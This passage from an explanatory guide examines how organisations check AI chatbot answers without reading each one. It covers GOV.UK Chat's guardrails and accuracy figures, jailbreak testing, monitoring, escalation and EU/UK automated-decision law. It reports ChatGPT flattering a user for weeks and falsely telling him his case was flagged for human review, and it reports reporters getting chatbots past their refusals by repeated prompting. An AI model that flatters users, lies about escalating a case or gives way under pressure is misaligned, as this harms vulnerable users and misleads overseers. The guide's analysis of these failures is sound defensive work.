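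Two public pilots followed. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in the web pilot, which began in 2024. In 2025, another 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in the GOV.UK phone app. The team released the chatbot to all app users on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and officially launched it on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

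The chatbot takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and no staff member reads the answer first. The team has also changed the system a good deal, including moving from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's, so results from different years are for rather different chatbots.

### One question's path through the system

Suppose a man wants to give his sister a house and asks the GOV.UK chatbot whether he will owe capital gains tax, a tax on the increase in an asset's value. The Government Digital Service's transparency record, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, describes the checks his question would have gone through in the 2025 app pilot.

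Pattern rules first search the question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If they find one, the system rejects the whole question and tells the user why. The man's question contains none of these, so it goes through. If he had pasted in his sister's email address, he would have had to ask again without it.

A language model then classifies the message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer, and picks one of several fixed ways to respond. It can also ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question, a feature that the team added after the web pilot. A separate guardrail blocks inappropriate questions. The man's question is polite, lawful and within the chatbot's scope, so every input check should let it through, but none of these checks determines whether he owes any tax.

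Next, the system looks for relevant guidance. GOV.UK has over 700,000 pages, but the team filters out those likely to contain personal data or otherwise unsuitable. This left about 100,000 pages in 2025, which the team split into roughly 700,000 passages. The system searches for the passages closest in meaning to the question, then ranks more current and authoritative types of document higher.

A passage can be close in meaning to a question and still not apply to the person asking. Guidance on giving a house to a husband or wife closely resembles the man's question, but in Britain gifts between spouses are usually free of capital gains tax, unlike gifts between siblings.

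Claude then writes an answer from the passages. The system also gives it each page's description and the headings above each passage, because a sentence such as "You do not have to pay" may apply only to the people named in the heading. The team instructs Claude to rely only on the guidance, and to give a partial answer if the guidance doesn't cover the whole question.

Finally, an output guardrail uses a language model again to check the draft's tone, language and quality, and to look for advice the service isn't supposed to give. If the draft passes, the man receives it with links to the pages the system used and a reminder to check them.

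### Why the team added a check on the answer

The output guardrail dates from July 2024. *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's record of the decision, explains that red-team testing had exposed several problems that the developers didn't think they could fix by rewording the model's instructions, so they decided to check each answer after the model had written it.

The team considered three designs. A separate call to a language model for each rule would have shown which rule an answer broke, but every call adds cost and delay. A model trained for the task might have been more accurate, but it needed many examples and would have needed retraining later. The team chose a single call to GPT-4o with all the rules in one prompt, because this had done well in tests and could be ready for the pilot. However, a long, complicated prompt might fail, and it would be harder to see why.

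At that stage, the developers worried most about false positives and considered misses acceptable in a closed pilot. That was reasonable for a small group of invited users, but they would need to reconsider the threshold before launching to the public.

An output guardrail can catch some failures that no input check could, such as an opinionated reply to an acceptable question. But the check described in the transparency record mainly covers how an answer reads and whether the service should give it. To detect a false answer about capital gains tax, the checking model would need to have learned the correct rule or to compare the answer with the right guidance.

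The check also makes users wait, because the system holds back the answer until it passes the guardrail. The team is considering showing the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, which users liked in tests. The developers would first have to redesign some of the guardrails, because users would be reading the opening before the full answer could be checked.

### 508 attempts stopped, one answer in ten inaccurate

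The March 2026 results put the two kinds of performance next to each other:

| | Jailbreak attempts | Answers to users' questions |
|---|---|---|
| What the team judged | Whether the guardrails stopped the attempt | Whether the answer met the standards of published guidance |
| Result | 508 out of 508 stopped | 90% accurate, up from 76% |
| Failures per 1,000 | None seen, but the true rate could be as high as 6 | About 100 |

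The figure of 6 comes from dividing three by the number of attempts, as in the test of plans for genetic experiments described earlier. It may overstate how well the guardrails work. The team could count only the attempts it recognised, so it might have missed a successful one that looked like an ordinary question. People who try to get past the guardrails in a pilot may also be less persistent than professional attackers. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found the chatbot resilient overall but noted that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail.

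Better jailbreak defences would barely improve the accuracy figure. If each attempt was a single question, jailbreaks made up about 2% of the 26,508 questions in the pilots. The guardrails stopped all of them, so the inaccurate answers were to other questions.

Accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, so the share of inaccurate answers fell by more than half, from 24% to 10%. The Government Digital Service credits its data scientists and better AI models. Its engineers also report that giving the model clearer instructions and more consistently formatted guidance significantly improved accuracy and completeness. These changes affect how the system writes an answer and don't change which questions it accepts.

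Accuracy figures also depend on how often a chatbot declines to answer. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions that fall within its scope. Out of 1,000 such questions, it would answer about 792 accurately and 88 inaccurately, and leave 120 unanswered. A team could raise the accuracy figure by making the chatbot decline more of the hard questions, so a buyer should ask for both the accuracy figure and the share of questions answered.

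The Government Digital Service reports the same level of performance in the weeks between the quiet release and the launch as in the recent pilot. If the rates were also the same, about 1,300 of the 15,000 questions got inaccurate answers, or fewer if many questions were out of scope.

### What counted as inaccurate

Many of those answers probably contained no false statement. The assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and answers rated inaccurate often addressed only part of the question. The 10% therefore includes both wrong and incomplete answers, and the March results don't separate them.

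Staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the web pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions from the app pilot. Experts from other departments help judge answers in their own subjects. For routine testing, the team uses a language model as a judge and has a set of questions, each with an "ideal answer".

Two of the automated measures are factual precision, the share of an answer's statements that are correct, and factual recall, the share of the necessary facts that it includes. Suppose the ideal answer to the man with the house contains four facts. A reply with three of them and nothing false has 100% precision and 75% recall. A reply with all four and an invented exemption has 80% precision and 100% recall. The invented exemption could easily do more harm than the missing fact, but a single accuracy figure would not distinguish between the two replies.

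The team also measures groundedness, or whether an answer sticks to the passages the system retrieved. This catches facts the model made up, but not an answer that faithfully repeats guidance meant for someone in a different situation, such as the rule for spouses.

### A house for a sister, and a heating payment

The man's question comes from a real test. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, asked the chatbot a series of common tax questions in the month it launched. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers.

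The chatbot answered one question well. When asked whether somebody with £5,000 of bank interest had to file a tax return, it correctly explained that the threshold for savings income is £10,000 and warned that other circumstances might require a return.

The chatbot wrongly told the testers that giving a house to a sister would not incur capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. Suppose the man bought a second house for £150,000, rented it out, and gave it away when it was worth £250,000. For tax purposes, he made a gain of £100,000 and may owe tax on it, although he received no money. If he believes the chatbot, he may find this out only when the tax authority contacts him.

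The third answer was partly right. The testers said they had a pension of £33,000 and asked whether they had to give back their heating payment. The chatbot began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is correct if the pension is the person's only income. But the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income, so a pensioner who also receives £3,000 in rent would be over it. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right page, but LITRG worries that people will read only the first line.

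This question was clear but lacked a fact, and only somebody who knew the rule would notice. A clarifying question ("Do you have any other income?") would have solved the problem, but the team introduced clarifying questions for ambiguous wording. A supervisor checking a Caddy draft might well have noticed the omission, and the adviser could then have asked the client.

Blocking all tax questions would have prevented the wrong answers, but also the good one about bank interest. Tax was among the subjects people asked about most in the weeks before the launch.

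LITRG found the chatbot less accurate than the official figure of 90%, though it acknowledged that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Both findings could be right, because the official figure is an average across all topics. If a quarter of questions were about tax and the chatbot got 75% of them right, it would need to get 95% of the others right to average 90%. Anyone who deploys a chatbot like this should measure its accuracy separately for each major topic, starting with those where mistakes harm users most.

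### The user as reviewer

The transparency record has a "Human review" field, where a department explains how people check a system's output. For GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service leaves this check to the user, who can see which pages the answer came from and is encouraged to verify it there. The same record lists jailbreaking and inaccuracy as separate risks. The Government Digital Service addresses inaccuracy through testing before release and warnings to users afterwards.

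GOV.UK Chat warns its users prominently. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three introductory screens, one of which reminds people that AI can make mistakes and that they should check the sources. The post refers to a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy", but an error rate of one in ten isn't small for someone deciding whether to give away a house, even if many of the errors are omissions.

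Users do have one advantage over a professional reviewer, since they know their own circumstances. The pensioner knows about the rent but doesn't know that it matters, and the first line of the answer gives him no reason to find out.

Links protect users against some errors better than others. If the model misreads the right page, a careful user can spot the mistake by following the link. If the system retrieves the wrong page, the link leads to that page and will seem to confirm the answer. To find an omission, the user has to read all the relevant guidance, which people use the chatbot to avoid. Whatever the legal effect of telling users to check answers, an organisation that relies on them to do so should at least count how many open the links.

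User satisfaction is no substitute for checking whether answers are correct. In a follow-up survey, 73% of app users found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64% were satisfied with it. These percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 people whose responses the team analysed in the app study, so they are only rough estimates. More importantly, satisfied users may have received wrong answers. For example, a man wrongly told that he can give his sister a house tax-free will probably be very satisfied with that answer.

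Staff read some conversations only after users have had their answers, and automatic monitoring flags possible problems for them.

### Official sources and old deadlines

America.gov, a chatbot that the White House launched on 29 September 2026, also limits its sources. It promises "simple answers only from official government sources". Gounder (2026), a doctor, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics for CBS News. It got some right and some wrong, as she reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*.

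Limiting a chatbot to official sources keeps out rumours and advertisements, but if an official page is mistaken or out of date, a chatbot that repeats it faithfully will be wrong too. America.gov's health answers cite agencies under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., so the quality of the answers depends on what those agencies choose to publish.

A government can also change which questions its chatbot accepts. On its first day, America.gov answered a question about fraud in the 2020 presidential election by citing federal assessments that had not found enough fraud to change the outcome. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot refused the same question a day later, replying, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." It still answered a question about Donald Trump's claims on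 inflation. It was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. Either way, users lost an answer that official documents supported, and measuring the accuracy of the remaining answers wouldn't reveal that loss.

Facts that change frequently cause a different kind of error. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search results. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people search for. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. The errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a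 deadline.

Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. About one in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through the developer interface instead of the ordinary website. The nonprofit had compared Claude's answers on the two and found them similar, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting. The objection matters less to an organisation that builds its own service on the developer interface, since its users will get the answers that interface produces. Only some safeguards,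 such as an instruction to look up current election rules, could have corrected a wrong date.

NPR also tried to get voting recommendations from five chatbots. All refused at first, but four produced lists of candidates after two or three prompts, often because the reporters had said they were in a hurry. So a product can fail to enforce its own limits and also get simple facts wrong.

Some acceptable questions got no answer. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no response, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A Spanish speaker who asks when to register may therefore be worse off even if every answer given is correct.

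### What an answer leaves out

The most detailed evidence on omissions comes from medicine. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on real messages in which family doctors and other generalists had asked a specialist for advice. A medical assistant ought to accept such questions. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do to the patient.

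The researchers counted both harmful recommendations and failures to recommend something the patient needed as errors. A doctor who followed only the AI's advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

For example, a good answer about a simple urinary infection recommends a urine test and a suitable antibiotic, and tells the patient which symptoms mean she should come back. An answer that leaves out these symptoms may contain only true statements. A filter that searches for dangerous advice will find none, because the danger comes from the omission. The chatbot's answer about the heating payment had a similar fault in its first line, which left out the condition on which it depended.

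The percentages probably overstate how many patients would come to harm. The automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. A competent doctor would also add some of the missing steps without being told. On the other hand, the researchers called an error severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed.

The study also calculated that if the doctor took no action, there would be potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a worse result than that of any AI system. An organisation that responds to these error rates by blocking medical questions should therefore consider what care its users would get instead. Blocking may be right if they would see a specialist the same day, but an imperfect answer could be safer if they would wait for months.

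Systems that search medical references before answering had the lowest error rates, which supports the general approach of GOV.UK Chat. All the systems did worse when the researchers added or changed details that didn't affect the correct advice. Testing each question in only one wording may therefore make a system look more reliable than it is.

Human involvement didn't reliably fill the gaps either. In a randomised trial with 101 physicians, those with access to an AI assistant wrote better plans than those without, but they often left out good recommendations the assistant gave them. The assisted physicians still scored lower than many of the AI systems alone.

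Reviewers find omissions more easily if they know in advance what a complete answer contains. Wu and colleagues' physicians rated the possible actions for each case, and the GOV.UK team wrote ideal answers to its test questions. A smaller organisation can write down what a complete answer to each of its fifty most common questions should contain, including the exceptions and conditions its staff would normally mention. It can then check the system's answers for omissions, which don't appear in a log of blocked requests.

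## What other checks take over the reviewer's work?

When a Citizens Advice supervisor reads one of Caddy's drafts, she can compare it with the guidance, notice that nobody asked about the client's other income, and remember correcting the same mistake yesterday. No single automatic check does all of this, so an organisation that stops reading every answer has to divide the work among several.

| Reviewer's job | What can take over part of it | What can still go wrong |
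|---|---|---|
| Catching factual errors | Output guardrails, links to sources | The source is wrong, or the answer omits something |
| Judging suitability | A narrow scope, clarifying questions, escalation | The user doesn't mention the fact that matters |
| Noticing patterns | Sample review, monitoring, complaints | The error is rare, or nobody acts on the pattern |
| Stopping misuse | Input and output guardrails | The request and the answer both look harmless |

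Taking responsibility is missing from the table because only people can do it.

### Comparing an answer with its sources

An output guardrail can catch factual errors if it has something to compare the answer with. If the assistant searches documents, the guardrail can use the passages it retrieved. The guardrail splits the answer into statements, and a language model judges whether the passages support each one. The system can then delete an unsupported statement, have the answering model try again, or hold the answer for a person to review.

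Like the GOV.UK team's measure of groundedness, this check catches invented facts but passes an answer that accurately repeats the wrong page. It also misses omissions, because it checks only what the answer contains. A second check could list the conditions in the guidance and look for each one in the draft. It might have flagged the answer about the heating payment for leaving out that the threshold applied to total income. But it would also raise many false alarms, since most conditions on a page don't apply to most people who ask.

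A guardrail that catches only invented statements has a limited benefit. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 answers are faulty, and the guardrail catches 90% of invented statements but no other faults.

| Fault | Before the check | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statement | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Wrong page | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Omission | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 73 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise a 90% catch rate for a check that removes only 27% of all faults, because the 90% counts only the kind of fault the check is designed to catch. A buyer can avoid being misled by sorting a hundred of its own system's wrong answers by cause before choosing a check.

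Some of the best evidence for output guardrails concerns misuse. Anthropic's exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together, roughly halved the rate of high-risk attacks compared with the older pair of classifiers. ChatGPT also has automatic blocks on replies that break its rules. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some replies had got past these blocks, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

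### A narrow scope, and links for the user

Limiting what a system may discuss prevents some errors before any check runs. GOV.UK Chat declines questions that government guidance doesn't cover, and the Government Digital Service says the system scores higher on government-related questions than widely used consumer assistants. This is modest evidence that a narrow scope helps, since the Service was assessing its own product and the systems differ in other ways.

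A narrow scope also makes testing easier, because testers can write questions for every topic only if the service covers a limited number, such as forty. The Open Data Institute (ODI) has released the code and data for CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark that tests whether language models answer questions about government services factually. The ODI concludes that public bodies need to test a system rigorously before use and define its limits. But a narrow scope does little to prevent mistakes on a hard subject, as the chatbot's answers about tax showed.

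Links pass some of the remaining fact-checking to the user. In the GOV.UK pilots, people said they appreciated being able to check answers at the source. That is evidence about what users like, and the published results don't say how many of them opened the links. The protection depends on two numbers:

share of wrong answers caught = share of users who open the link × share of those who then notice the error

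If 20% of users open the link and half of those notice the error, users catch 10% of wrong answers. A much smaller share will notice when the link leads to the wrong page.

An organisation can count clicks from its own logs. To measure how many users notice errors, it can give volunteers answers with known errors and see who finds them. The GOV.UK team ran 99 remote usability tests with five timed tasks per participant, and a similar test could easily include a planted error.

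### What a clean sample proves

Sample review is the closest substitute for the reviewer who notices patterns. Suppose staff read 300 randomly chosen answers and find nothing wrong. To work out what this proves, let p be the true share of bad answers and n the number that staff read. The chance that one random answer is good is 1 − p, so the chance that all n are good is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

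(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n answers contains no bad ones, the true rate of bad answers is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 300 answers the limit is 1%, which still allows up to 10,000 bad answers in a million.

| Answers read, none bad | Upper limit on the true rate | Bad answers this allows in a million |
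|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as much reading. At two minutes per answer, reading the sample in the last row would take 1,000 hours. If staff find one bad answer instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so one bad answer in a sample of 300 gives a limit of about 1.6%.

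The rule assumes the readers recognise every bad answer, but the experiments on human review suggest they won't. If readers catch only a share c of the bad answers they read, the limit becomes 3/(n × c). The doctors in the PcMED experiment caught about a third of the faulty drafts. If the readers also caught a third, a clean sample of 300 would show only that the true rate is below about 3%.

The rule also assumes a random sample. For the 508 failed jailbreak attempts on GOV.UK Chat, the limit of 3/508, or about 0.6%, would be fair if future attempts resembled those, but attackers drop methods that fail and copy ones that work. If a reliable method exists that none of the pilot users knew, the 508 failures are no evidence about it, and attackers could succeed with it close to 100% of the time the day after somebody posts it online.

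Anthropic's public demonstration of its classifiers went much like this, with five days of failures before the first success.

Repeated attempts at the same idea are also less informative than the same number of independent attempts. If the 508 came from 50 people who each tried variations on one idea, the team tested only about 50 ideas, and the limit would be nearer 6%.

### Reading the riskiest answers first

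Staff can find rare errors sooner if they read more of the answers that are likely to be bad. Suppose a service sends a million answers, of which 50,000 concern money or deadlines. One in 100 of those is bad, compared with one in 10,000 of the rest, so there are 500 bad answers in the risky group and 95 outside it. The table compares three ways to choose 300 answers to read.

| How staff choose 300 answers | Chance of finding at least one bad answer |
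|---|---|
| At random from all answers | 16% |
| 200 from the risky group, 100 from the rest | 87% |
| All 300 from the risky group | 95% |

A reader who picks answers at random will go through about 1,700, on average, before finding a bad one, compared with about 100 in the risky group. If staff read 60 answers a day, the random search takes about four weeks and the search in the risky group about two days.

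The middle row is usually the best choice. Someone has to decide in advance which subjects are risky, and a sample drawn only from those can't reveal a problem in a subject that everyone thought was safe. The 100 answers from outside the risky group will expose a common fault there, but they are a weak check, since finding no bad answers among them only limits the rate of bad answers in that group to about 3%.

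When staff sample this way, they have to weight the results by each group's share of traffic to estimate the overall error rate. If 2 of the 200 risky answers are bad and none of the other 100 are, the raw rate is 2 in 300, or 0.67%. But risky answers make up only 5% of the traffic, so the estimate for the whole service is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0%, or 0.05%, which is less than a tenth of the raw rate.

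Reading past conversations can lead to improvements. While studying the web pilot, the GOV.UK team noticed that the chatbot sometimes gave no answer because of how people had phrased their questions, so it added clarifying questions. The team would not have understood the problem as well from a log of blocked requests.

Usually only the organisation can draw such a sample. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) points out that only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, so outside auditors may have to ask users to donate their chats. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, contrasts this with social media, where researchers can at least study public profiles.

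### Complaints that nobody answers

A complaint can bring an error to light that no classifier was looking for, but only if somebody reads it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested how OpenAI handles complaints in September 2025. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and had two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and one about eating disorders. They then reported the 20 most harmful replies through OpenAI's form for users in the European Union. According to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the company answered one report within two weeks. That answer came after seven days and neither identified the report nor addressed the content.

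Someone may have read the other 19 reports without replying, and all the reports came from one account at about the same time. But a user who gets no reply can't tell whether anyone read the complaint. Users who never hear back will probably stop reporting errors, and the organisation then loses a free source of information.

The number of complaints is also a poor measure of the number of errors. If sample review suggests that a service sends 500 bad answers a month and ten people complain, each complaint stands for about 50 bad answers. An organisation that knows its own ratio will treat three similar complaints in a week as a serious warning.

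### Watching whole conversations

Most guardrails check a single message or exchange, but some dangers appear only over a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards worked better in short conversations. The model might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its rules many messages later.

OpenAI has since tried giving the model short "safety summaries" of earlier context. In its tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. The safety improvements suggest that context helps a good deal, but a deployer can't tell from the percentages alone how many unsafe replies remain.

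A monitor can also flag conversations for a person to read, but on a large service this creates a lot of reading. Santa Clara University cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the company would need nearly 1,200 full-time reviewers for this problem alone. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would add about 8 million false alarms a week.

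No company will have people read that many flagged cases, so the monitor has to rank them by severity, and reviewers should start with the most severe. A bank with 10,000 conversations a day has a much easier task. If its monitor flags 0.5% of them, two people can read all 50 in a morning.

### A million words

A flag protects people only if it leads to action. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation lasted about 300 hours and more than a million words. Adler (2025), who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, analysed all of it with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

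OpenAI and MIT had developed classifiers that detect, among other things, whether a chatbot agrees with everything a user says, and OpenAI had made them public. Adler ran them on the transcript. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers found "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, and that more than 90% of the messages affirmed that he was special.

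These flags came after the event. Landymore notes that OpenAI had not said it was using the classifiers on live conversations, so the evidence doesn't show that the company saw the warnings and ignored them. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

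Adler chose a conversation that he knew had gone badly. Before anyone uses these classifiers to trigger a review, they need to know how often they flag harmless chats. A chatbot that agrees with someone's holiday plans might trigger some of the flags too. Still, a monitor could look for conversations in which most messages are flagged for days, which should be much rarer.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It falsely replied that it had done so and that the case was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not trigger a human review or see whether an automatic system had flagged anything.

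Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself and described severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. When he asked the team to pass his case to the safety or legal staff, he got a general message about AI making mistakes. Adler has some sympathy for the support staff, who receive an enormous number of questions and often have no training for a crisis. Those conditions explain the replies, and they are also a reason to give support staff a simple way to hand over cases they can't judge.

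OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company said it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, for example by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks in long sessions.

### 377 flagged messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege in their lawsuit, Raine v. OpenAI, that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. They say the system scored 181 of these above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, yet no safeguard ended a conversation or alerted his parents.

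If these figures are right, the classifier was good enough to identify him as a user in danger. Even a rule that selected only messages scoring 90% or higher would have given a reviewer 23 to read. A rule based on the number of flags in a week would also have identified him. The complaint alleges that the system gave the last image he sent a self-harm score of 0%, so a monitor that considered only the latest message could have missed the most urgent moment.

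OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. Both sides' figures could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a hotline 100 times without any person learning that the user is in danger.

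Courts have not settled who is liable. In December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still pursuing their claims in San Francisco.

### A flag that did reach a person

In June 2025, OpenAI's automatic system detected a ChatGPT account that seemed to be furthering violence. Human reviewers examined it and banned the user, but the company didn't tell the police. Eight months later, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), Canadian police alleged that the same user had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge.

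The flag and the hand-over to a person both worked here, but the reviewers' rule for emergencies was the weak point. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the rule required. The company had since relaxed the rule, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account to the police under the new criteria.

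The ban also failed to keep the user out. OpenAI discovered a second account only after the suspect's name became public.

Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the killings. A looser rule will also send the police to more people who were writing fiction or venting anger, and OpenAI has to weigh this against the risk of missing a killer. It seems right to accept more false alarms when many people could die, as long as trained people read each case before anyone calls the police.

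OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure after these changes. Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. Users can appeal a ban. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

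OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the contact a short alert without details of the chat. The feature addresses the gap that the Raine family describes, but only for adults who sign up beforehand, and people in a crisis may not have done so.

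### What escalation needs

Organisations need enough staff for the busiest hour, because staffing for the average can leave cases waiting. Suppose a service escalates 240 cases a day, an average of 10 an hour, and each takes ten minutes to review. Two people on duty at all times can handle 12 an hour. But if 30 cases arrive in one evening hour, 18 will be waiting at the end of it, and the last of those will wait another hour and a half. Even this level of staffing takes at least nine full-time employees, because two people on duty around the clock work 336 hours a week.

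The response time should depend on how fast the harm can happen. A wrong date for a deadline next month can wait until morning, but a threat of suicide can't. OpenAI says it tries to review Trusted Contact cases in under an hour. An organisation that sets a target like this should also record how often it meets it, especially at night.

Reviewers need the authority to act on what they read. OpenAI's reviewers could ban an account, but the support staff who answered Brooks apparently only sent advice. At a bank, the person who reads escalated cases should be able to contact the customer directly to correct an answer, and to switch off a topic the chatbot keeps getting wrong. If she has to wait for a weekly meeting, several thousand more customers may get the same wrong answer before then.

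Some cases also need a professional whom the service doesn't employ, or someone with access to the user's records. In the GOV.UK pilots, some people wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal information, which the chatbot didn't offer. The Government Digital Service says it is working on a way to hand users over to the right department.

An emergency rule should be written down before the first emergency. It has to specify which signs count as an emergency, whom the reviewer calls and what she may disclose, and it should also cover what the system does while the user waits. A fixed reply with a helpline number is safer than one the model composes itself, and the model must not claim that help is coming if nobody has been alerted. Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly.

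An organisation can test the whole chain cheaply by having a member of staff pose as a user in trouble at three on a Sunday morning, ask the chatbot to get a person, and measure how long that person takes to reply.

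## When does the law still require a person to check?

Few laws require a person to read everything an AI system writes. The strictest cover decisions that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan, and some kinds of health care. Others let the organisation decide whether to review outputs, but require a label or disclaimer on text that nobody has reviewed. An input guardrail doesn't count as human review under either kind of rule.

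### Decisions that software may not make alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A bank's chatbot may tell a customer which mortgages are available without anyone reading the answer first, but Article 22 applies if the same system turns down her mortgage application.

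A company may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still ask for a person to intervene, give her side and contest the result. An organisation that automates such decisions therefore needs staff who can reopen them. If it decides 10,000 applications a month and 2% of applicants ask for a person, staff have 200 cases a month to reconsider.

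A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

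The ruling matters to companies that sell scores as well as to those that use them. A firm that ranks job applicants could itself be making the decision if employers nearly always follow its ranking. An employer can check its position by counting how often its staff depart from the ranking. If they follow it in 995 of 1,000 cases, the employer will need good evidence that they are really deciding.

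In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision instead.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, organisations may automate most significant decisions without first qualifying for an exception. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin.

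A lender in Manchester can therefore automate refusals just to save money, while a lender in Munich can do so only if an exception applies. Both need people to handle challenges to those refusals.

### What makes a review meaningful

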